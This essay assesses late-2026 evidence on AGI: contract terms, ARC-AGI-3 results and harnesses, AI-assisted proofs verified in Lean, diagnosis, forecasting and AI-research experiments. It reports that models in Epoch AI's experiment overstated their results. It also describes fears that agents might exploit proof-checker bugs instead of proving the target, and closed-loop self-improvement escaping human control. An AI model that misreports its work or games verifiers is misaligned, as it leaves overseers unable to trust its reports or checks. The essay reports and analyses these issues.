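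In October 2025 the companies added the panel of experts that would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified a declaration or until the end of 2030, whichever came first. The passages Willison quotes specify who would judge, but not by what standard. On 27 February 2026 the companies said the definition and the process were unchanged.

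Two months later, on 27 April, Microsoft and OpenAI replaced the arrangement with fixed dates. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products now runs through 2032 and is no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the technology site The Verge take that phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies.

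Two companies with excellent lawyers and strong reasons to be precise tried to define AGI using a general description, a sum of money and a panel, then settled on fixed dates instead. That is decent evidence that AGI is too vague to serve as a legal trigger, but it doesn't show that the idea is empty. Businesses like certainty, and the same deal changed the exclusivity and revenue terms, so the companies may have had several reasons to drop the clause.

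### Tools and workers

The comparison with electricity would look doubtful if a model could do nearly everything a person does at work, because an electric motor makes a worker more productive but still needs the worker. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put a version of this objection to Nadella. He imagined copies of one model working throughout the economy and learning on the job as people do. Unlike human employees, the copies could pool what they learned, so a single model would end up knowing every job.

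Automating the last few tasks in a job might have an especially large effect on output. If software does a fraction f of the work instantly and a person does the rest, that person's output can rise by a factor of at most 1/(1 − f). The limit is twice the old output at 50%, ten times at 90%, and a hundred times at 99%. At 100%, the number of people no longer limits output, and a firm that wants more work done can run more copies of the software. In this sense the human level is special, because the largest change comes when software can do the whole job.

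But the same arithmetic counts against the usual definitions. The charter requires a system to do "most" work, and a system that did 60% of a job would multiply the limit by only two and a half. So a threshold may well exist, but it would be much higher than the one people argue about.

Narayanan doubts that f ever reaches 100% in most office jobs. He expects AI to take over the tasks people understand well enough to specify, while people keep the essential "interstitial" work between those tasks, which is hard to formalise. He and Kapoor are also very sceptical that firms will be able to use agents as "drop-in replacements" for staff without careful testing.

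The disagreement is about whether models can never do that leftover work or just cannot do it yet. New employees pick up most of it without written instructions, by watching colleagues and making mistakes. A model that learned the same way could presumably pick it up too, and Patel's scenario assumes such a model. Today's models keep no lasting memory of the job, which for now supports Narayanan's view.

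### Narrower milestones

Many researchers have stopped using AGI as a marker and watch for the automation of AI research instead. The idea, now called recursive self-improvement, goes back to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity could design still better machines and so start an "intelligence explosion". Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes the expected sequence, in which AI automates most of the work of building AI, progress speeds up sharply and produces superintelligence, and the world changes very soon afterwards.

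Automated coding is the easiest of these steps to observe. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, notes that Anthropic said in May that Claude had written 80% of the code the company merged. Narayanan takes this as a warning against reading too much into percentages. People had expected software output to explode and engineers to become obsolete once AI wrote almost all the code, but neither happened. He expects the same when AI does most research tasks. He points out that the highest level on Anthropic's chart of how much of its own research it has automated is still at zero. Even that level seems to mean full autonomy on single tasks, which is far short of an AI building its successor.

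A more direct measure is whether AI research has sped up. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's benchmark scores had improved as much in the past year as they would previously have in two. It attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI help with writing code, "with substantial uncertainty". On the simplest reading, that help accounted for about 0.8 of the extra year's progress. Salvaggio is suspicious because Anthropic commissioned the report, removed the most useful evidence from the public version, and was about to sell shares to the public. Those are good reasons to be cautious about the figure. Even if it is right, a doubling is not an explosion, which would require each gain in speed to produce another at least as large.

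In *AI #193*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that the company "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous models. The statement commits Anthropic to more than Brockman's "AGI era" commits OpenAI, because investors can hold a company to its prospectus.

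Narayanan and Kapoor never ruled out recursive self-improvement as a threshold. In 2025 they conceded that they might be wrong about it and called for early-warning systems, adding that AGI and recursive self-improvement could each arrive without the other. In July 2026 Narayanan made the exception part of the thesis, telling a machine-learning conference in Seoul that the framework holds "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks the pattern. In his September note he went further and argued that human control could fail at the point where AI improves AI in a closed loop with no people involved. He thinks regulating that loop would be better than limiting computing power. He still denies that such a loop would necessarily lead to superintelligence, because the remaining bottlenecks lie outside the AI.

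His note predates OpenAI's mathematical results of October and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, so it doesn't give his view of them. A proof doesn't strictly contradict a theory about how slowly technology spreads, but Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the idea of recursive self-improvement, sees a connection. In a post reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Yudkowsky says that people had named proving the Riemann hypothesis in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, more often than any other problem. He expects the methods behind the proof to work on anything that "you can definitely test", including making AI better.

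Other writers close to the no-threshold view had changed their views little by late November. Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, had argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) that no explosion was imminent. The economics writer Noah Smith, who published that piece, said on 20 November in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) that he was "increasingly skeptical" that the debate over a threshold was the right one to have. Williams, writing two days later about the limits of responsible scepticism, thought it would be wrong to dismiss people who expect superintelligence soon.

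Yudkowsky's inference depends on how much of AI research people can check as quickly, and with as little computing power, as a proof in Lean. A new training method may look good in a small experiment and fail in a large one, and finding out takes time and a great deal of computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor listed these requirements among the bottlenecks in 2025, and greater mathematical skill does not remove them.

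## Can the models learn new things as people do?

Learning can mean working out an unfamiliar task while doing it, or keeping what one has worked out and getting better at it over months. Few tests separate the two, because people do both with the same brain. Language models do them by different means, and have become much better at working out unfamiliar tasks than at retaining what they learn and improving on it. The main evidence on how well they work out unfamiliar tasks comes from ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark that ARC Prize built around its definition of AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person does.

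### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small video games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and has at most seven controls: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing happens until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal.

ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how the designers tried to keep players from relying on prior knowledge. The games contain no letters, numbers or conventions such as green for "go", and assume only basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. Each has at least six levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones require players to combine what they learned earlier, so a player who gets through a level by luck tends to get stuck soon after. Twenty-five games are public. ARC Prize keeps another 55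 private for testing commercial models and 55 more for its annual competition. The private games are harder than the public ones and mostly work differently, which limits how much a developer can gain by training on the public set.

ARC Prize measured human performance by paying members of the public to play games they had never seen, in 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize included it in the benchmark only if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions taken by the players who completed it. If an even number of players completed the level, ARC Prize uses the higher of the two middle counts.

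ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games. A LessWrong user, momom2, objected that this baseline comes only from those who succeeded and does not show how an average person would score. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* supports the objection. It reports 342 attempts at the public games, of which only 145, or 42%, ended with the whole game solved. Two of the 14 people who tried the game bp35 finished it. A typical participant would therefore score well below 100%, even on the easier games, and a model that scores 100% has done better than most participants.

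### How the score works

The technical report gives this formula for each level:

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

- h is the human baseline, in actions.
- a is the number of actions the model took.
- S is the score for the level, and is zero if the model never completes it.

Suppose the baseline is 10 actions and a model needs 20. Then h/a is 0.5, and the score is 0.5² = 0.25, or 25%. A model that needs 100 actions gets 1%. The cap of 1.15 stops one lucky shortcut from making up for poor play elsewhere. (The official scorer, as quoted in *VISTA* (2026), squares the ratio first and caps the result at 1.15, which makes a difference only when a model is faster than the baseline.)

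Later levels count for more. In a game of five levels, the weights run from 1 to 5 and add up to 15. If a model matches the baseline on the first four levels but needs twice as many actions on the last, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 × 0.25)/15 = 75%. If it never finishes the last level, it scores 10/15, or 67%. The final result is the average over all the games.

The scoring rule counts only moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that it does not penalize internal computation, so a model can work through thousands of possibilities between moves without lowering its score. People can also think between moves without penalty, but not on that scale. The score therefore measures how much experience of a game a player needs, but not how much thinking the player needs to use that experience.

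### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.5%. Squaring the ratio exaggerated the gap between models and people, as momom2 said, but not by much. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the baseline number of actions, so a completed level would be worth at most five times as much if the ratio were not squared, and Opus 4.6 would have scored at most 2.5%. Models that spring scored low mainly because they failed to finish levels.

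In *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 recorded games to see why the models went wrong. The models often identified what a key did but not what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. By its sixth move, Claude Opus 4.7 had identified that one key turned the container and another dipped it, but it never worked out how to use them together. The models also mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout. Sometimes they won a level despite misunderstanding how the game worked. Opus completed the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the mistaken assumption that a click teleported its character, then kept clicking in the second level, which required pushing shapes into place.

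Scores rose quickly over the summer.

| 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Harness that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

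The November figures for the standard harness come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, and the other November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. That page doesn't label the harness used for Fable's 97.7%, but it was presumably the more generous one, since Fable scored 81.2% with the standard one.

In the harness that kept its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used on average 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline. ARC Prize had expected that even a model able to solve the games would need far more exploration than a person, but admitted in September that this was wrong for the best models. Once these models understand a game, they play it in about as few actions as people do.

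The models still cost much more than human players. Astra's 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one solved.

Few models can do this. In October, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5% on the original ARC puzzles, which require inferring a rule from a few examples, but only 5.8% on ARC-AGI-3. Meta's Muse Spark Open scored 0.4%, about the same as the best models in spring. The result therefore applies to a handful of systems from three companies, not to language models in general.

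### The model or the system around it

Astra's two scores come from the same weights run in two different harnesses. The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move and keeps only its visible replies. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features of OpenAI's interface to preserve that reasoning between moves and to condense long conversations instead of cutting them off.

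OpenAI had pressed for this since the summer. After GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% in the standard harness, OpenAI ran its own test in which Sol kept its reasoning, and reported that it beat Claude Opus 5. OpenAI argued, The Decoder reported, that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model. ARC Prize replied that it used one standard setup to compare companies fairly.

Both points are reasonable, but they address different questions. Measuring how much better Astra is than Sol requires the same harness for both. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticizes much of the coverage, including its own, for comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, when the fair comparison was 62.7% with 7.8%. On that comparison, the score still rose eightfold within two months.

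The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, because it lets a model keep its reasoning between moves, as the volunteers in San Francisco could. It doesn't give the model any knowledge of the games. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, against 35.2% in the standard harness. This suggests that keeping a good record of the game matters more than thinking hard about each move.

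A harness can also contain its human developers' ideas about how to solve the games, in which case the score partly reflects their work. The technical report describes a harness from Duke University that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. To show how little a score on the public games can mean, ARC Prize released a "harness" that gets 100% on all of them by replaying the moves of human players. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), models wrote each game's rules as a program, checked it against what had happened so far, and used it to plan. NVIDIA (2026) announced in August that its agent system had raised Claude Opus 5 from 30% to 100%. Neither system changed the models' weights. These self-reported results don't show by themselves how much of the strategy came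 from the model.

It makes sense to judge the whole system when the software around the model is general, meaning it would be the same for a game, a spreadsheet or a legal file. The system should get less credit when people wrote the software with these games in mind. By that rule, Astra's 99.9% counts, because the adapter uses features that any developer can switch on for any task. This outcome partly matches a prediction in the technical report that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the companies' own products, as step-by-step reasoning had.

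The models may also have been trained on similar tasks. ARC Prize believes this happened with its earlier puzzles, either deliberately or by accident. Google's Gemini 3 once used the correct colour code for those puzzles in its reasoning without having been given it. Keeping games private reduces the risk, but ARC Prize concedes that some could leak when it tests models over a company's servers. Its competition is stricter, because entries run offline on games that no company has seen. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, according to Faisal. This result shows that a system can score highly without leaked answers, but it doesn't show generality, because competitors prepare their systems for this kind of game.

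### Why ARC Prize does not call this AGI

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but not AGI, mainly because the games are so limited and orderly. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, every game has a definite end, and someone designed it to be solvable within about twenty minutes. Few of the things people have to learn are like that. A new manager who tries a way of running meetings may wait months to see whether it worked, and even then may not know why. Astra's result doesn't show whether models learn as well when the feedback is that late and vague.

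In spring ARC Prize published its human data with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Six months later, AI had achieved the result that ARC Prize had said would count as beating the benchmark. ARC Prize acknowledged this but still held that AGI had not been reached. Critics of the sceptics will see this as changing the standard after it was met. But the technical report had already called the gap between AI and people a moving target that would need new tests, and ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI. Its definition does cover "any" skill, however, so it can always ask for another test. The next one, ARC-AGI-4, is due in early 2027, and Faisal reports that it will look for the ability to invent new ideas.

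### What is left when the task ends

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test lasting memory. A model has to apply what it learns on one level to the next, which ARC Prize calls continual learning, but this happens over minutes or hours. The notes in the standard harness last for only one game, and playing the games doesn't change the model's weights.

Developers have practical reasons for freezing the weights. One set of weights serves millions of users at once, so if every conversation changed it, one customer's errors or secrets could turn up in another's answers. Giving each customer a separate copy would avoid this but would be expensive. Developers also couldn't be sure that last month's safety tests still applied to weights that had since changed. Finally, the same weights store many abilities together, so training a network on new material alone tends to damage its existing abilities, a problem known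 as catastrophic forgetting.

Changing weights during use is possible on a small scale. In 2024 the best entries in ARC Prize's competition briefly trained a model on the few examples in the test puzzles, and reached 53.5% on the original benchmark. This method has since become less necessary for this kind of test. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 competition without training on the test games. It learns about a game only through the text it reads and the files it writes.

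The simplest substitute for lasting memory is a long context, the stretch of text a model can take into account at once. But the context fills up. A single frame of an ARC-AGI-3 game has 4,096 cells, so 250 frames come to more than a million numbers. Summaries save space but lose detail. Files hold much more, and the model can look things up in them. Frieder's agents keep lists of confirmed rules and of ideas they have ruled out, along with reusable scripts. Writing programs is closer to acquiring a skill than taking notes is. In another setup, where Astra could run code, it wrote one program to find its way through a maze game, a second to handle combat and a third to predict the movements of patrols.

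Files can also pass from one model to another. Agno, a company that makes software for agents, gave notes written by GPT-5.6 to Google's smaller Gemini 3.7 Flash. The smaller model's score on the games rose from 37 to 96, and it used a third as much text per game. People cannot pass on experience so easily. But a player who follows a good walkthrough can also score well without having learned much. The experiment is good evidence that notes can preserve what a model has discovered, but weaker evidence that they make a model better at discovering things.

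Notes also preserve mistakes. Opus 4.7 still held its false theory about teleporting when it reached the next level, and a false theory in a permanent file could do harm for much longer. Some knowledge is also very hard to write down. An experienced nurse may see that a patient is getting worse before being able to say what has changed, and a page of advice from that nurse won't teach a beginner to see it too. People develop this judgment through many small corrections over a long time. The nearest equivalent in a language model is training, which stops before the model starts work.

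### A test that would settle it

It doesn't seem to matter whether the learning is stored in the weights or in files, as long as it lasts and keeps growing. Hendrycks and colleagues would disagree that files are enough, but an employer or a patient would have little reason to care about the difference.

A test of this would have to run for months. A model and a group of new employees could start the same unfamiliar job on the same day, with new cases each week. The testers would fix the harness beforehand and bar outside notes and retraining by the developer. They would also run a second copy of the model and wipe its files every night. Comparing the two copies would show how much the first had retained, and the employees' results would provide a human baseline. At the end, the employees and both copies would repeat some tasks from the first week to check that new lessons had not displaced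 old ones.

The objection about memory would no longer hold if the model kept improving for as long as the employees did. Benjamin Todd estimated in early 2026 that a model could learn from about a week of experience, which implies that it would stop improving in the second week.

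## Do results in mathematics and science show general ability?

Language models may not remember what went wrong a few days earlier, but in autumn 2026 they proved mathematical statements that people had failed to prove for decades, and in one case for 167 years. Many who expect AGI soon think a system that can do this will be able to do much else. Sceptics reply that mathematics suits machines unusually well because a computer can check the answers.

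### OpenAI's October results

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts, which its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an "internal frontier model" that the public could not use. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups. If each group corresponds roughly to one problem, OpenAI published a result for about 9% of the problems. That is a very high rate for open questions, but the famous successes still come from a much longer list of attempts.

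The journalist Chen (2026) reports in *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* that each result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, a premium version of the chatbot. So the model did not need a huge search for each problem, however much computing its training took.

OpenAI translated some of the proofs into Lean, a proof-checking language, and warned that others might contain errors. Aaronson wrote that by 20 November, no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed retraction, but several without one had.

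### The Riemann hypothesis

One of the October results concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how regularly the prime numbers are spread. Primes become rarer as numbers grow, and near a large number x about one number in ln(x) is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances predicts about 78,630 primes below a million. There are actually 78,498, about 130 fewer. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, the error in the predicted count below x never gets much larger than the square root of x, which is 1,000 when x is a million.

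Riemann put this in terms of the zeta function, which encodes the primes. The function equals zero at infinitely many points, and his hypothesis is that all the ones that matter lie on a single line. OpenAI's model proved that they lie at most 3/8 away from it. This "quasi-Riemann" result limits the error in estimating how many primes there are up to a given number to roughly the 7/8 power of that number, while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly the square root. For primes up to 10²⁴, those limits are about 10²¹ and 10¹². Human experts have worked through this proof, unlike other recent AI proofs, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

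According to Scientific American, a team at Anthropic prompted Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, but the model quickly abandoned the attempt. It then worked on a related question and raised the known minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%.

A specialist, Levent Alpöge, led the successful attempt. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that he is a number theorist and a junior fellow at Harvard who now works at Anthropic. He worked with a Claude model that Anthropic had not released. The timeline in Alpöge's announcement, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises, begins with an idea from OpenAI's 6 October release and ends on 16 November.

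That idea goes back to Sergei Stepanov, who used it to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in simpler number systems. To put an upper limit on N, the number of solutions of an equation, Stepanov built a polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so N is at most d. If the polynomial vanishes m times over at each solution, each solution counts as m of the d zeros, so N is at most d/m. Mathematicians call m the multiplicity, and a proof needs high multiplicity to get a tight limit. There is no obvious way to get it with ordinary whole numbers, because the method depends on differentiation and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number.

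Alpöge planned to combine two ideas that had worked in a simplified setting, and steered the work towards the right counterpart in the real problem. He and Claude then looked at imitating multiplicity with a chain of operations called theta lifts. Claude proposed using √X links for a sum over the numbers up to X. Alpöge thought this suggestion would make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", and wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He also said that Claude was the expert in parts of the argument and he was not.

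So the plan came largely from humans, but the model did much of the difficult mathematics. Comparing this with the failed attempt doesn't show that a model needs someone like Alpöge to succeed, because the model may have changed between the two attempts, and OpenAI's October results certainly gave the second a better start.

### How people checked the proof

Alpöge released no conventional paper, only about 17 million lines of Lean code. Lean breaks an argument into steps so small that a short program, called the kernel, can test each one against fixed rules of logic. The day after the announcement, a joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the proof on four grounds:

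1. The statement is the right one. Experts in Lean and number theory had already vetted the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's version.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted an exported copy that could not run hidden code.

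In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs in proof checkers, and some people feared that an agent might exploit one instead of proving what it was asked to prove. The fourth ground responds to this fear. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Breitner wrote a checker that comes with a mathematical proof of its own reliability, in time for the community to use it on the Riemann hypothesis. He has not yet seen an agent try to exploit Lean without a person telling it to.

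Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own check of the proof. His *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) records that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version about 76,000 lines long, less than a two-hundredth of the original. Six different kernels accepted it.

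The hypothesis is proved, but hardly anyone yet understands why it is true. Rubinstein's draft guide, which he wrote with the help of three AI systems, is 265 pages long and still relies on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. The philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and must give them insight.

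Their complaint does not affect whether the hypothesis is true or whether a model helped to establish it. But it does draw attention to an uneven ability. A mathematician who has found a proof can usually explain the main idea to a colleague over lunch, while Claude's written explanation ran to more than 250,000 pages. No program can check whether an explanation is any good. (There is apparently something to explain, since the Lean and Mathlib communities refer to "the new ideas in this proof", contrary to what Gary Marcus had heard.)

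### What experts had expected

Days before the announcement, the central Metaculus forecast for settling the Riemann hypothesis was 2035. *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026) reports that Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, had suggested 2050 a month earlier. The Metaculus figure was probably a little out of date, because many forecasters don't update their answers, but as Zvi says, nobody could read it as 2026. Claude did no better when asked about a proof within a 40-day window. It put the chance at 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

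The surprise matters because OpenAI tried 4,000 problems and published the successes, which makes it reasonable to suspect that the machine solved whichever ones happened to be easy for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky answers that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance. One of them, Andrew Sutherland of MIT, said in 2024 that he wouldn't want to meet an AI that could prove it, and two years later he was helping to check the proof.

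Someone suggested that the problem must have been easier than expected. Nate Soares, who like Yudkowsky warns about superintelligence, accepted this but replied that finding radically better AI algorithms might be easier than expected too. Yudkowsky's argument rules out cherry-picking among mathematical problems, but it leaves open whether mathematics is itself a cherry-picked field.

### VP and VNP

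Three days after the Riemann announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two classes of calculation, VP and VNP, which are algebraic relatives of the better-known P and NP. Roughly, P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP those whose solutions it can check quickly. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that in Valiant's version the variables can take many values, such as any fraction, instead of just 0 and 1.

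Both proofs use the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the permanent is ad + bc, while the more familiar determinant is ad − bc. For a 20-by-20 table, both formulas combine about 2.4 billion billion products, but the minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only thousands of operations. The permanent belongs to the class VNP, and the two companies' models proved that it has no comparable shortcut, which puts it outside VP and shows that the two classes differ. Whether P and NP differ is still unknown. Lance Fortnow, who wrote a book on that problem, called the new result the most important of the year so far in his field.

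Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended problem. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already confirmed that it did. For VP and VNP, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic's paper acknowledged that only AI readers had judged whether the formal statement matched the problem. Human experts could check this far more quickly than they could read the proof.

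### Why a perfect judge helps so much

An automatic checker first helps a model during training. The model attempts the same problem many times, the checker passes or fails each attempt, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. A model that succeeds once in a hundred tries will produce about ten correct proofs in a thousand, and can learn from those ten without anyone reading the other 990. The developer can repeat this for every available problem, with no disagreement between graders. Training on human judgments is slower and less reliable, since a model may learn to please the grader, as ChatGPT did when it learned to be wordy.

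A checker helps again when the model is in use, because the model can make many attempts and the checker can reject the wrong ones. Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt. Over 5,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%, and a perfect checker will find it. If the checker wrongly accepted 1% of the bad attempts, it would pass about 5 correct proofs and 50 bad ones, so about one in eleven accepted proofs would be correct.

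If each step of an argument is 99.9% reliable, an argument with 5,000 unchecked steps has more than a 99% chance of containing at least one error. A model that can check each step as it goes can correct errors before building on them.

All this is a good explanation of why progress came first in mathematics, but it does not fully explain the results. Lean rejects bad steps but does not propose good ones, and mathematicians have had it for more than a decade without it leading them to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. There are also far too many possible proofs for blind guessing to find a long one, so something else has to suggest steps such as the √X.

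Benchmark scores give weak support to the objection that models do best where answers can be checked automatically. FrontierMath consists of unpublished problems written by mathematicians, with answers that a program can check. According to OpenAI figures collected by AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the benchmark's hardest tier. The same model scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, which tests expert knowledge in many academic subjects, even with tools. But scores on different tests are not directly comparable, and the exam also has fixed answers, so the gap may be due more to differences in the questions than to whether the answers can be checked.

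### Physics, diagnosis and forecasting

Physics so far gives mixed evidence on whether models do well only where a machine can check each step. In November Nathaniel Craig, a physicist visiting OpenAI, supplied a strategy for a long-standing problem in defining the Standard Model, the accepted theory of particles and forces, on a grid of points. Astra led the detailed proof work, with Lean as a check. Craig called the outcome "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". The same month Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford and OpenAI, posted a proposed quantum theory of gravity that he had developed with Astra using about 400 million tokens. Physicists are still disputing the theory, and although a proof checker could test its algebra, only observation can show whether gravity behaves as it proposes.

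The evidence from medicine is much stronger. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) describes a study that Microsoft published in Science on 22 October 2026. The company's system, MAI-DxO, and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases. Both had to ask questions and order tests before naming a diagnosis, as a doctor does, instead of reading a summary. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system correctly diagnosed 83% and the physicians, who could use reference materials, 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system correctly diagnosed 80% and the physicians 47%.

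In such a case, the system gets no signal that a diagnosis is wrong, so it can't use one to try another. This seriously undermines the view that the models succeed by guessing and checking. It counts less against the claim about training, because developers can train on old cases with known diagnoses. The comparison also somewhat favors the system, since a hospital would send the hardest cases to specialists and a simulated patient can't be confused, frightened or unconscious. Still, the system also led by 33 points on the more typical emergency cases, so its advantage was not limited to the hardest ones.

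Forecasting is a cleaner test because nobody can look up the answer to a question about next month. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that in September 2026 AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines and had never been won by an AI. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. Their lead was similarly small in spring 2026, but a year earlier it was 20 points.

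A forecaster cannot make 5,000 forecasts and keep the right one, because the event has not happened yet. The forecaster has to weigh incomplete evidence and commit to one probability. Developers can train models on past questions, so forecasting also provides feedback, but it is slow and noisy. An event with a 10% chance sometimes happens, which makes a good forecast look bad. On these results, the best bots have still roughly matched skilled people, which suggests that at least some of their ability does not depend on perfect checking.

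Diagnosis and forecasting still resemble mathematics in that someone other than the model chooses the question, and there is eventually a right answer.

### Can models do AI research?

Open-ended research includes choosing the question and deciding whether the answer is worth anything. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two research questions from then-unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two questions are a very small sample, but the pattern is what the objection predicts, because a program can check that code runs, while only an expert can judge whether the finding is convincing.

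An experiment by the research group Epoch AI supports neither side as clearly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the group asked two models to invent an AI training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of an ability to invent.

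The models failed at this task even though one can measure how much a training method improves a model, which should make it something "you can definitely test", in Yudkowsky's phrase. The likely reason is that a training experiment takes time and money, while Lean can reject a bad step in a proof almost at once. If one run costs $50, then $5,000 buys a hundred attempts, and a method that works in a small run may fail in a large one. It may therefore be more useful to compare fields by how many reliable test results a model can get than by whether they have a checker. AI research provides far fewer such results than pure mathematics.

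Häggström, a mathematician, expects the best systems to be able to start improving themselves within months. He thinks mathematical ability has a lot in common with skill at AI research, and points out that software engineering and cybersecurity have advanced just as dramatically. Epoch AI's result counts against his forecast, but not decisively, because Epoch tested older public models and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from a newer, unreleased one. Others have revised their views less drastically. VentureBeat reports that on 25 November Shane Legg of Google DeepMind brought forward his nearly two-decade-old timeline for AGI.

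### Feats of different systems

No one has shown that a single system can achieve all these results. MAI-DxO made the diagnoses, various bots made the forecasts, and an unreleased version of Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis.

AGI Society made this point in September about the announcements that accompanied GPT-6 Astra. Within days of those announcements, OpenAI disclosed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the prize problems, about whether the equations of fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra only put it into a form a computer could verify. The proof therefore shows something about what OpenAI can build, but it is not evidence that Astra is generally intelligent.

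The point is correct, and it weakens any argument based on adding up the best score in each field. Similarly, no one person is both a Fields medallist and a great diagnostician, and nobody infers from humanity's combined achievements that a particular person is capable of all of them.

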